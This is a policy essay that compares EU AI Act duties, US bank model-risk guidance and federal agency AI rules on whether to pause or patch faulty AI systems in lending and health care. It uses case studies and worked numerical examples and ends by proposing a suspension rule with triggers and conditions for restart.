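The high-risk rules for lending were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

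The amendment postponed Articles 20 and 26 but not Articles 72, 73 and 79. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the monitoring and reporting duties for providers as applicable since 2 August 2026. In practice, nobody has to follow them yet, because the article that defines high-risk systems was also postponed. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a set of Commission slides about the original proposal, explains that no system legally counts as high-risk until that article applies, so duties that apply only to such systems "do not yet have practical effect". The final law kept this structure.

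| Duty | Lending models | AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls (Article 20) | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer suspends use (Article 26) | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Provider monitors and reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally since 2 August 2026; in practice from 2 December 2027 | Formally since 2 August 2026; in practice from 2 August 2028 |
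| Authorities act against risky systems (Article 79) | Since 2 August 2026, but with few rules to enforce | Since 2 August 2026, but with few rules to enforce |

Article 79 covers more than high-risk systems, so authorities can already use it. But it allows them to order a correction only if a system breaks the Act, and most of the rules that a faulty lending or diagnostic model might break do not apply yet. Until they do, such faults have to be handled under other laws, such as those on medical devices and discrimination.

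One of the rules already in force requires companies to deal with known faults. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such images, if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent this misuse and to correct cases it observes or others report.

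### Why an old model may escape

The high-risk rules will not apply to every system even in 2028. If a company puts a system on the market before the rules start, the rules will apply to it only if the company later changes its design significantly. Otherwise, the company can keep supplying the system to new customers without complying. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

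This exemption spares companies from redoing the paperwork for products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to prefer small adjustments to proper repairs. Suppose a lender has used a credit model since 2026 and discovers in 2029 that the model underestimates one group of borrowers. If the lender leaves the model alone, the duties to suspend, correct and report do not apply. If the lender replaces the model's target or otherwise redesigns it, it may have to meet all the requirements for a new high-risk system.

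How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change. Retraining with the same inputs and target might not qualify. If it does not, a lender could update its model every month for years without coming under the Act, even if the model ends up behaving very differently from the version first sold.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

The US has no general law like the AI Act. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the nearest equivalent for banks, guidance on "model risk management". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced a 2011 document, SR 11-7. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

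SR 26-2 covers learned models that score loan applicants, but not software that follows written rules. It recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened, set thresholds for acceptable performance, and keep checking whether changes in customers, products or markets have made the model less accurate. It also recommends critical review by independent experts with enough influence to change the model. These recommendations apply to models that banks buy as well, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret. The guidance also recommends assessing risks across models, since several can fail together if they share data or assumptions.

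Under the guidance, a model that no longer performs as expected "may warrant overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment". An overlay is a correction that staff make to a model's output, such as adding two percentage points to every forecast of default during a recession. All three are ways to keep a model in use while repairing it. The guidance does not advise banks to suspend a failing model. It mentions limits on use only as a possible precaution when a bank uses a model before finishing its checks because of an urgent business need.

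The 2011 guidance went further, advising banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight limits, until they had resolved the deficiencies.

SR 26-2 is also not binding. It "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe or unsound banking.

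There is a reasonable case for this approach. A bank knows its own models and fallbacks better than a regulator does, and if it had to suspend a model after every missed threshold, it would often replace a slightly inaccurate model with a worse fallback. Banks also lose money when their models underestimate defaults, so they have good reason to correct that kind of error.

The incentive is weaker for errors that mainly harm customers. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 guidance covered adverse consequences in general. If a model wrongly rejects 500 creditworthy people, the bank may never notice the lost profit, which may also be too small to trigger a threshold. On the day SR 26-2 was issued, the OCC withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, including its appendix on legal compliance, according to the OCC's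 *Model Risk Management* (2026).

### Generative AI in banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must rely on its own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance therefore covers a simple statistical model that sets credit limits but not a language model that reads an applicant's documents and drafts the decision.

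The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. That request would only collect views. The agencies would still have to draft guidance afterward, and it might be as loose as SR 26-2.

### Federal agencies and the argument about Grok

The US government has set stricter rules for its own use of AI than for banks. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as a diagnosis at a veterans' hospital or a ruling on a benefits claim. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards, including testing before use, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. An agency must safely stop any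 high-impact use that does not meet them. A senior official can waive a safeguard in writing, for example if applying it would increase the overall risk.

The memorandum comes closer to the EU's duty to suspend than anything in the bank guidance does, but it requires an agency to stop using an AI system if the safeguards are not in place, whether or not anyone has found a fault. This resembles the proposal for medical device clearances that expire unless the maker supplies evidence.

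In early 2026 Public Citizen and other advocacy groups published an open letter urging OMB to tell agencies to stop using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had produced sexual images of real people without their consent. The groups argued that the government had to suspend it because OMB's own guidance requires agencies to discontinue systems with severe risks that they cannot adequately reduce.

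The letter is persuasive about the need to investigate Grok, but less so about a legal duty to suspend it everywhere. The memorandum regulates particular uses of AI, not products. Using Grok to summarise public reports might not count as a high-impact use, and some of the Defense Department's work could be exempt because the memorandum does not cover national security systems. The version supplied to agencies might also have had different safeguards from the public one. The groups had a stronger case on high-impact uses. A known failure of a product's safeguards is good reason to test it again, and an agency that could not show adequate testing after April 2026 would have had to stop the high-impact use or obtain a waiver.

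### One lending fault under both sets of rules

Suppose a German software company starts selling a loan-scoring model in January 2028, after the EU's high-risk rules for lending have taken effect. (The company, the bank and the figures are invented.) The model has learned that people whose income drops for several months often default. This is true of people who have lost their jobs, but much less true of people returning from parental leave, who are mostly women and whose income soon recovers.

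On Monday 5 March 2029 an analyst at a German bank splits the results by reason for the drop in income. In 2028 the bank received 600 applications from people returning from parental leave and approved 180. The model had forecast that about 14 of the 180 would have defaulted by now, but only five have. If the forecast were right, there would be less than a 1% chance of so few defaults. The model is therefore overestimating the group's risk, and the bank has probably rejected many people who would have repaid. The bank's lawyers conclude the same day that it has probably broken EU law on sex discrimination.

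A US bank with $50 billion in assets uses the same model and makes the same discovery on the same day.

| Step | German bank and its supplier | US bank and its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the model | Bank suspends it and informs the company and the financial supervisor without undue delay | No duty under SR 26-2 |
| Report the incident | Company reports by 20 March at the latest | No duty under SR 26-2 |
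| Find the cause | Company investigates without delay, and informs the supervisor before making changes that could affect the evidence | Bank decides when and how |
| Correct the model | Company acts immediately once it has reason to think the model breaks the Act | Bank considers an overlay, adjustment or redevelopment, with no deadline |
| Official action | Supervisor takes appropriate measures within seven days of the report | Possible only if the bank has broken the law or acted unsafely |

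If the company had sold the model to banks in several EU countries and the same discrimination had occurred there, it might have had to report by 7 March. The dates would also change if the supervisor were not satisfied. If it completed its own evaluation, found that the model broke the Act and ordered a correction on 9 April, the company would have at most 15 working days, until 30 April, to correct the model. If the company had first sold the model in 2026 and not significantly changed its design since December 2027, none of the AI Act duties in the table would apply.

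The US bank is unlikely to face federal action. The error makes it turn away good customers, which costs it some profit but does not threaten its safety. Federal agencies have also given up disparate-impact claims under the main lending law, and nobody meant to discriminate against parents. A state attorney general might still bring a case. SR 26-2 is addressed to banks and places no duties on the software company, so the bank would have to rely on its contract to get the error fixed.

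The German bank's pause also has a drawback, because its fallback may be slower and may make the same mistake about parental leave. The AI Act does not require the bank to check the fallback for these problems before switching, although the bank would have good reason to.

Neither set of rules expressly requires a bank to contact the 420 people returning from parental leave whom it rejected in 2028. In the EU, they will have a right to an explanation of the model's role in the decision, but they have to ask for it, and most will not know that anything went wrong. The Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs, generally for at least six months, so a deployer other than a bank could already have deleted most of the records from 2028. Banks must keep the logs with the documents that financial law requires, which may preserve them for longer and make it possible to find the people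 affected.

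## Pausing or patching: what the cases show for and against each

The EU's duty to suspend a risky system and the US advice to adjust a failing model reflect different guesses about which response does less harm. The cases offer some evidence, but in nearly all of them the organisation chose its own response and nobody measured the effect the alternative would have had.

| Case | Type of error | Who noticed | Time to detection | Response | Fallback | Result |
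|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Software bug | Senior staff | Almost at once, but after 90 minutes of unread warnings | Live fixes, including a rollback that spread the fault | Not trading | Lost over $460 million in 45 minutes |
| Sepsis alert: too many alerts | Probably dataset shift | Nurses | Three to four weeks | Full pause of alerts | Doctors and nurses alone | Relief for nurses; effect on patients unknown |
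| Sepsis alert: missed cases | Proxy target and label leakage | University researchers | About three years | New version, while hospitals kept using the old one | Not used | Better accuracy, slow adoption |
| Health-needs algorithm | Wrong proxy target | University researchers | Years | Maker tested a new target for a later version | Not used | Gap in illness fell 84% in tests |
| Stanford's surgical triage tool | Incomplete written criteria | The hospital's own team | Within five months | Continued use while the team traced the errors | Physicians alone | Criteria needed more work than the language model |
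| Legal research tools | Invented and misstated law | Judges, opposing lawyers, auditors | Different for each filing | Courts punished lawyers; providers updated tools | Ordinary research | Errors continue |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Wrong rules | Claimants, their lawyers, agency staff | About 18 months to the first lawsuit | Partial pause, then a review | Decisions by staff | About 44,000 findings reversed |
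| Upstart: approval gap | Possibly none | Outside monitor | Up to 18 months | Continued lending, more tests | Not used | No agreed remedy |
| Upstart: tightening | Overreaction to noisy data | The company | About a quarter | Patch while lending | Not used | Perhaps 58,000 fewer loans |

Device recalls are missing from the table because the main studies do not record whether hospitals stopped using the devices.

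The people who ran a system usually noticed the faults that lost them money or made work for them. Knight's staff saw the unwanted shares, the nurses had to answer the alerts, and Upstart lost revenue. When a fault harmed patients, benefit claimants or loan applicants instead, outsiders usually had to find it, and they took much longer. Stanford's triage tool is the exception, because the hospital had planned to check for faults.

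Only a minority of AI incidents seem to lead to a pause of any kind. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the responses described in 6,893 records from three databases of AI incidents. In each database, between 19.5% and 25.2% of the records mentioned a restriction or withdrawal, a category broad enough to include break reminders that OpenAI added to ChatGPT. Each record rests on a single news article, which may report a promise the company did not keep. The study does not measure whether any response worked.

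### The case for a required pause

A pause stops the harm while the cause is still in dispute. Michigan's agency later reversed about 34,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, or roughly 1,550 for each of the 22 months the system ran. If these findings came at an even rate, stopping when claimants sued in April 2015 would have prevented more than 4,500 of them. The agency could have paused without knowing which rule was wrong, and the genuine fraud cases could have waited.

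Pausing also keeps the system as it was when it failed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about a system applies only to the exact configuration tested, and stops applying when the model, its documents or its tools change. This happened in the audit of Upstart. But storing a copy of the old version preserves the evidence too, so this is a weaker reason to pause than the first.

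Another argument is that organisations in a hurry fix the symptom rather than the cause. After its first trading error in 2011, Knight corrected the system involved but did not ask what else could send mistaken orders. Two guides to medical AI warn against this. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart imaging, tells developers to find the precise cause of a decline in performance before they change the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option after an investigation, not an automatic response to every shift in the data.

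A pause gives people time to investigate, but it doesn't ensure that they will. The University of Michigan's hospital, for example, paused its sepsis alerts and then brought back the same faulty version. A duty to pause therefore achieves little unless it also sets conditions for restarting.

Supporters also expect makers to look harder for faults if a fault can take their product out of use. Car recalls provide some evidence. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) studied 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011. It found that increases in the size of recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. Reliability improved more at firms whose cars shared more parts and factories. If the comparison holds, AI companies that build many products on one model might also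 improve more.

Companies may learn less from corrections they are forced to make, however. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, examined US car recalls from 1966 to 1999 and found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from mandated ones, which seemed to produce shallower learning. They measured learning by the fall in later mandated recalls. This measure may overstate what carmakers learn from voluntary recalls, because a carmaker that gets used to recalling cars on its own leaves fewer recalls for the regulator to order. Owners usually keep driving a recalled car until it is repaired, so both studies are better evidence about costly corrections than about pauses.

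### The case for patching in use

When a system is stopped, its work still needs to be done. Stanford's triage tool flagged 94% of suitable surgical patients. Physicians had found only 55% before it existed, although the two figures come from different patients and standards. The tool's main fault was flagging too many unsuitable patients, so a pause would have saved physicians time but probably left many suitable patients without shared care.

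The case for continuing to use the old sepsis model was much weaker, because at Michigan its predictions before treatment began were no better than chance. Four health systems argued that patient care depends on such alerts. An organisation that makes this argument should have to show how well its staff do without them.

Every diagnostic or lending model makes mistakes, so a rule that required a pause after each serious one would shut down every model. That is a good argument against a badly chosen trigger, but it would not have given Michigan's unemployment agency a reason to avoid a pause. Judges upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings that people appealed, a rate no reasonable standard would accept.

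Frequent pauses could teach staff to assume that each new alarm is false. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling dangerous faults in the most advanced AI models, suggests requiring more evidence for more disruptive responses. A company would need little evidence to filter some outputs, but a great deal to shut a model down. Hospitals could do the same. If a weekly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an alarm could prompt someone to read 50 records, but it should not switch anything off.

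### Whether forced stops discourage reporting

If reporting a fault leads to an expensive pause, people may keep quiet, and a systematic error will then last longer. The closest parallel is livestock disease, where a farmer who reports one sick animal may lose the whole herd.

*Understanding the knowledge, attitudes, and practices of stakeholders*, a survey in the Philippines, suggests that culling without enough compensation is one reason African swine fever goes unreported. The authorities there cull pigs within a set distance of a confirmed case, including pigs with no symptoms. In Nepal, *Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to avian influenza among poultry workers* found that only 4% of workers said they notified the authorities about sick or dead birds. Culling without enough compensation may be one reason, but so may shame or not knowing whom to tell. In *Norwegian farmers' vigilance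 in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs*, 87% of farmers rated government compensation as important or very important to reporting scrapie, a fatal brain disease. All three studies rely on what people told researchers, which may differ from what they do.

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). Parliament later made reporting compulsory, confidential and free from punishment. Flight International's *Eurocontrol* attributes the earlier reluctance to report to fear of career and legal consequences. The Danish figures are fairly strong evidence that exposure deters reporting, but no report there led to a forced stop.

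None of these studies compares reporting before and after the introduction of a mandatory stop. The objection is plausible, then, but unproven.

A regulator could still reduce the risk by protecting the person who reports and spreading the cost of a pause. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies might pool such losses, as shipowners do in mutual insurance clubs. The regulator could also rely less on voluntary reports. The nurses, claimants and researchers who found many of the faults in the table had little to lose from a pause. The provider or deployer has the most reason to stay silent, so the trigger should be a measurement that it has agreed in advance to make.

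### A worked example

Suppose that each week a hospital uses an AI tool on 1,000 patients and catches 5 cases that clinicians would miss without it. One type of scanner, used for 10% of the patients, then starts producing images that the tool misreads. Dolin and colleagues list changes in equipment among the usual causes of declining accuracy. On that scanner, the tool no longer catches any extra cases, and clinicians who trust it miss 3 cases a week that they would have found alone.

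The tool still catches 4.5 extra cases a week on the other scanners, while the fault adds 3 missed cases a week on one. Continuing as before therefore gives a net gain of 1.5 cases a week, a full pause gives no gain, and switching the tool off for the faulty scanner alone keeps all 4.5. A full pause is better than continuing only if the fault adds more than 4.5 missed cases a week. It is never better than the partial pause, as long as the hospital has identified the right scanner.

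Often the hospital will suspect the scanner without being sure. If it is wrong and the affected patients are spread evenly across all the scanners, a pause on one type removes only a tenth of the harm, along with a tenth of the benefit. The next table compares the fault above with a more severe one. Positive numbers are extra cases caught each week, and negative numbers are extra cases missed.

| Missed cases the fault adds | Continue | Full pause | Partial pause, right scanner | Partial pause, wrong cause |
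|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.35 |
| 10 | −5.5 | 0 | 4.5 | −4.95 |

With 3 added misses, the partial pause is better than continuing if there is at least a 5% chance that the scanner is to blame. The hospital gives up very little by trying it. With 10 added misses, a wrong guess does a lot of harm, and the partial pause is better than a full one only if the hospital is at least 52% sure of the cause. Knight's situation on 1 August 2012 was like the second case. Its losses were enormous and it did not know which server was at fault, so it should have disconnected the whole router.

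Suppose the supplier offers a quick patch, while a properly tested repair would take eight weeks. If the patch works, the hospital regains the missing half case a week, or 4 cases over the eight weeks. If it fails and leaves the fault as it was, the hospital loses 3 cases a week compared with the partial pause. Assume staff notice the failure after one week and switch the tool off on that scanner again. The patch is worth trying if its chance of failure is below 4/7, or 57%.

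But a patch can also spread the fault, as Knight's rollback did. If the tool went wrong on every scanner, it would catch no extra cases and add 30 missed ones a week, which is 34.5 cases a week worse than the partial pause. For the patch to be the better choice, the chance of such a failure would have to be below about 10%. If staff took four weeks to notice, which is more realistic with so few cases, the limits would fall to 25% for the harmless failure and about 3% for the one that spreads. The severity of a possible failure therefore matters more than its likelihood. The hospital can limit the severity by installing the patch only on the faulty scanner, so that a failure cannot reach the other 900 patients.

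The example leaves out false alarms and assumes that clinicians are as good without the tool as they were before the hospital bought it. It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Continuing to use the tool saves 1.5 patients a week overall, but only by letting 3 others on one scanner come to harm. Few people would accept that trade if a partial pause were available, and even fewer would if the affected group were an ethnic minority.

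### Responses between the extremes

O'Brien and colleagues list five ways a provider can respond: block some users, limit how often people use the model, remove particular abilities, forbid particular uses, or shut the model down. They were concerned with catastrophic dangers, such as help with designing a pathogen, and these responses work only if the provider controls access to the model. A graded response is just as useful for ordinary errors. Pan and colleagues describe a newer scale for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. As the risk grows, the response moves from additional logging to pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm the action, blocking it, or isolating the whole system.

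A partial pause is usually the best first step if someone can identify the affected cases. In one version, the provider restricts most customers but exempts those who would suffer most without the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical misuse case in which a company limits how many prompts customers can send each hour, but exempts safety-critical customers such as emergency services. Such an exemption is less suitable for a systematic error, because the customers who would suffer most without the model may also be those for whom a wrong answer is most dangerous.

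Rollback is quick, but it requires an earlier version that was free of the fault and can still handle current inputs. Knight's old code could not handle the inputs it received after the rollback. The health-needs algorithm would have had no fault-free version to restore, since it had predicted costs from the start.

An organisation can use shadow mode to test whether its fallback is worse than the AI tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a trial at Penda, which runs primary care clinics. From January to April 2025, Penda showed an AI tool's alerts to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, recording its alerts without showing them. Penda used this design to introduce a tool, but a hospital could use it to suspend one. If Michigan's hospital had hidden the sepsis alerts from a randomly chosen half of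 its wards, it would have learned whether patients did worse without them. However, nobody should be left exposed to a clearly dangerous fault for the sake of an experiment.

Tighter human checking has the worst record in these cases. Doctors corrected very little of the health-needs algorithm's error, and Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled. Reviewers need evidence that the system did not use, such as weekly wage records or the text of a court's opinion, and time to read it. Restricting how a system is used can take less work. A law firm might let its research tool find cases but forbid lawyers to rely on its summaries of rulings, which take the longest to check.

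### Licences that expire

All of these responses begin after someone has found a fault. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) suggests another approach for health AI systems that keep changing and that nobody can monitor properly. A regulator would license such a system for a short period, after which it would have to pass its validation tests again. The hospital would also need a plan for removing the system safely, including if its provider goes out of business.

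Expiry could be useful outside medicine too. A one-year licence for MiDAS would have run out around October 2014, ten months before the agency stopped the automatic findings. A reviewer who looked at the appeals would have had good reason to refuse renewal. But reviewers have to test something different at renewal than at first approval, since the health-needs algorithm would have passed every yearly check of its cost forecasts.

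For a model that changes every few weeks, like Upstart's, a calendar date matters less than the date of the last update. It would be better to require new tests after a significant change and keep the expiry date for systems whose makers have stopped testing. Ending the licence after every change, as the argument of Pan and colleagues might seem to imply, would lead companies to delay repairs.

A lapsed licence also pauses the system completely, however good or bad the fallback is. The regulator should therefore be able to extend the licence briefly when people would be worse off without the system, as long as the provider collects the missing evidence.

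### A rule with triggers, a time limit and conditions for restart

The arguments on both sides point towards a rule that requires a quick decision but not always a full pause. The rule could have four parts.

- Before using a system, the deployer sets limits for its inputs, its outputs and its confirmed results, including results for the groups most likely to suffer from an error. It also names who may stop the system and who may restart it.
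- If the system crosses a limit, the deployer must pause it for the affected cases. If nobody can tell which cases are affected and the harm is severe, the pause covers all of them.
- The deployer may continue only if it records evidence that the fallback is worse for the affected people. That permission lapses after 30 days unless new evidence supports it.
- The system returns to full use only after it has passed agreed tests.

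Parts of this are already common advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop, with temporary suspension if safety is at risk. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* calls for public health agencies to specify in advance what would lead to retraining or suspension. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, guidance from a privacy professionals' association, advises companies to check whether their staff know who can decide to stop a system.

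The power to pause a system can be widely shared. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pause it by pulling a cord, and O'Brien and colleagues report that Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after complaints about defects. Hospitals could similarly let nurses pause an alert on their own ward.

The early limits should cover data problems. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large health care organisation. Missing and late inputs gave early signs of trouble, while the confirmed outcomes needed to measure accuracy arrived late. A hospital can count missing inputs every day with very little effort. These checks would not reveal a fault present from the start, so they cannot replace limits on results.

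A forced stop can be short and limited to one country. After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details in 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that OpenAI blocked access in Italy, corrected several of the violations and restored the service that spring, while the investigation continued. The case is a poor guide to hospitals, because most people could manage without a chatbot for a few weeks.

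Before restarting a system that seems to be fixed, the deployer should rerun the saved cases that went wrong. *PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating every test that preceded the original release, which also helps catch answers that the repair has broken. The deployer could then run the repaired system silently on the affected group. If nobody can find the cause, a cautious restart with closer monitoring may still be reasonable for a system that helps many people, but not for one that issues penalties.

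Someone other than the system's daily users should approve the restart, as happens in medical trials. When a participant in a COVID-19 trial fell ill, the company could pause the trial while an independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to resume. Regulators then reviewed the recommendation. O'Brien and colleagues note that this process can be cumbersome, since AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. For most AI tools, approval from a hospital committee would be enough.

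The next table applies the rule to the cases.

| Case | What would trigger the rule | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | The $2 million account limit, within about a second | Router off, most of the loss avoided |
| Sepsis alert: too many alerts | Number of alerts a day | The same pause, but a test on the new patients before restart |
| Sepsis alert: missed cases | Sensitivity before treatment, if the hospital measured it | A pause by 2021, or a written case for continuing |
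| Health-needs algorithm | Nothing, unless someone compared scores with illness | None before outside researchers found the fault |
| Stanford's surgical triage tool | Share of unsuitable patients flagged | Continued use, with a deadline for better criteria |
| Legal research tools | False quotations, which a program can count | Fewer false quotations, but no change in misstated rulings |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Share of appealed findings that judges overturned | Automatic findings and collection stop months earlier |
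| Upstart: approval gap | An approval ratio below 0.90 | A decision on the fairer model by a fixed date |
| Upstart: tightening | A sharp fall in conversion | Much the same patch |

The rule would have made the most difference at Knight and in Michigan's unemployment agency, where the warning signs were in their own records. It would have done nothing about the health-needs algorithm, because no one responsible for it was measuring the right outcome. The sepsis alert falls between these cases, because a hospital that had measured the cases it missed might have paused the alert on the wards but kept it in the emergency department, citing the trial at MetroHealth.

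Upstart is the hardest case for the rule. An approval gap does not prove that a model is wrong, and an older scoring method might have a wider gap. Pausing the model for Black applicants alone would be absurd if the fallback were to refuse them loans. The deadline would be the useful part of the rule here, because the monitor and the company argued for years without having to settle on a model. For medical devices, the rule would require each recall notice to state whether hospitals must stop using the device in the meantime. Researchers could then count how often hospitals had to stop.

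This test favors the rule, since it is easy to choose good triggers for faults that are already known. It also includes few systems that were working well, so it cannot show how often the rule would pause one for no reason. A hospital or lender could find out before adopting the rule by applying the proposed limits to several years of its own records and counting the pauses they would have caused.
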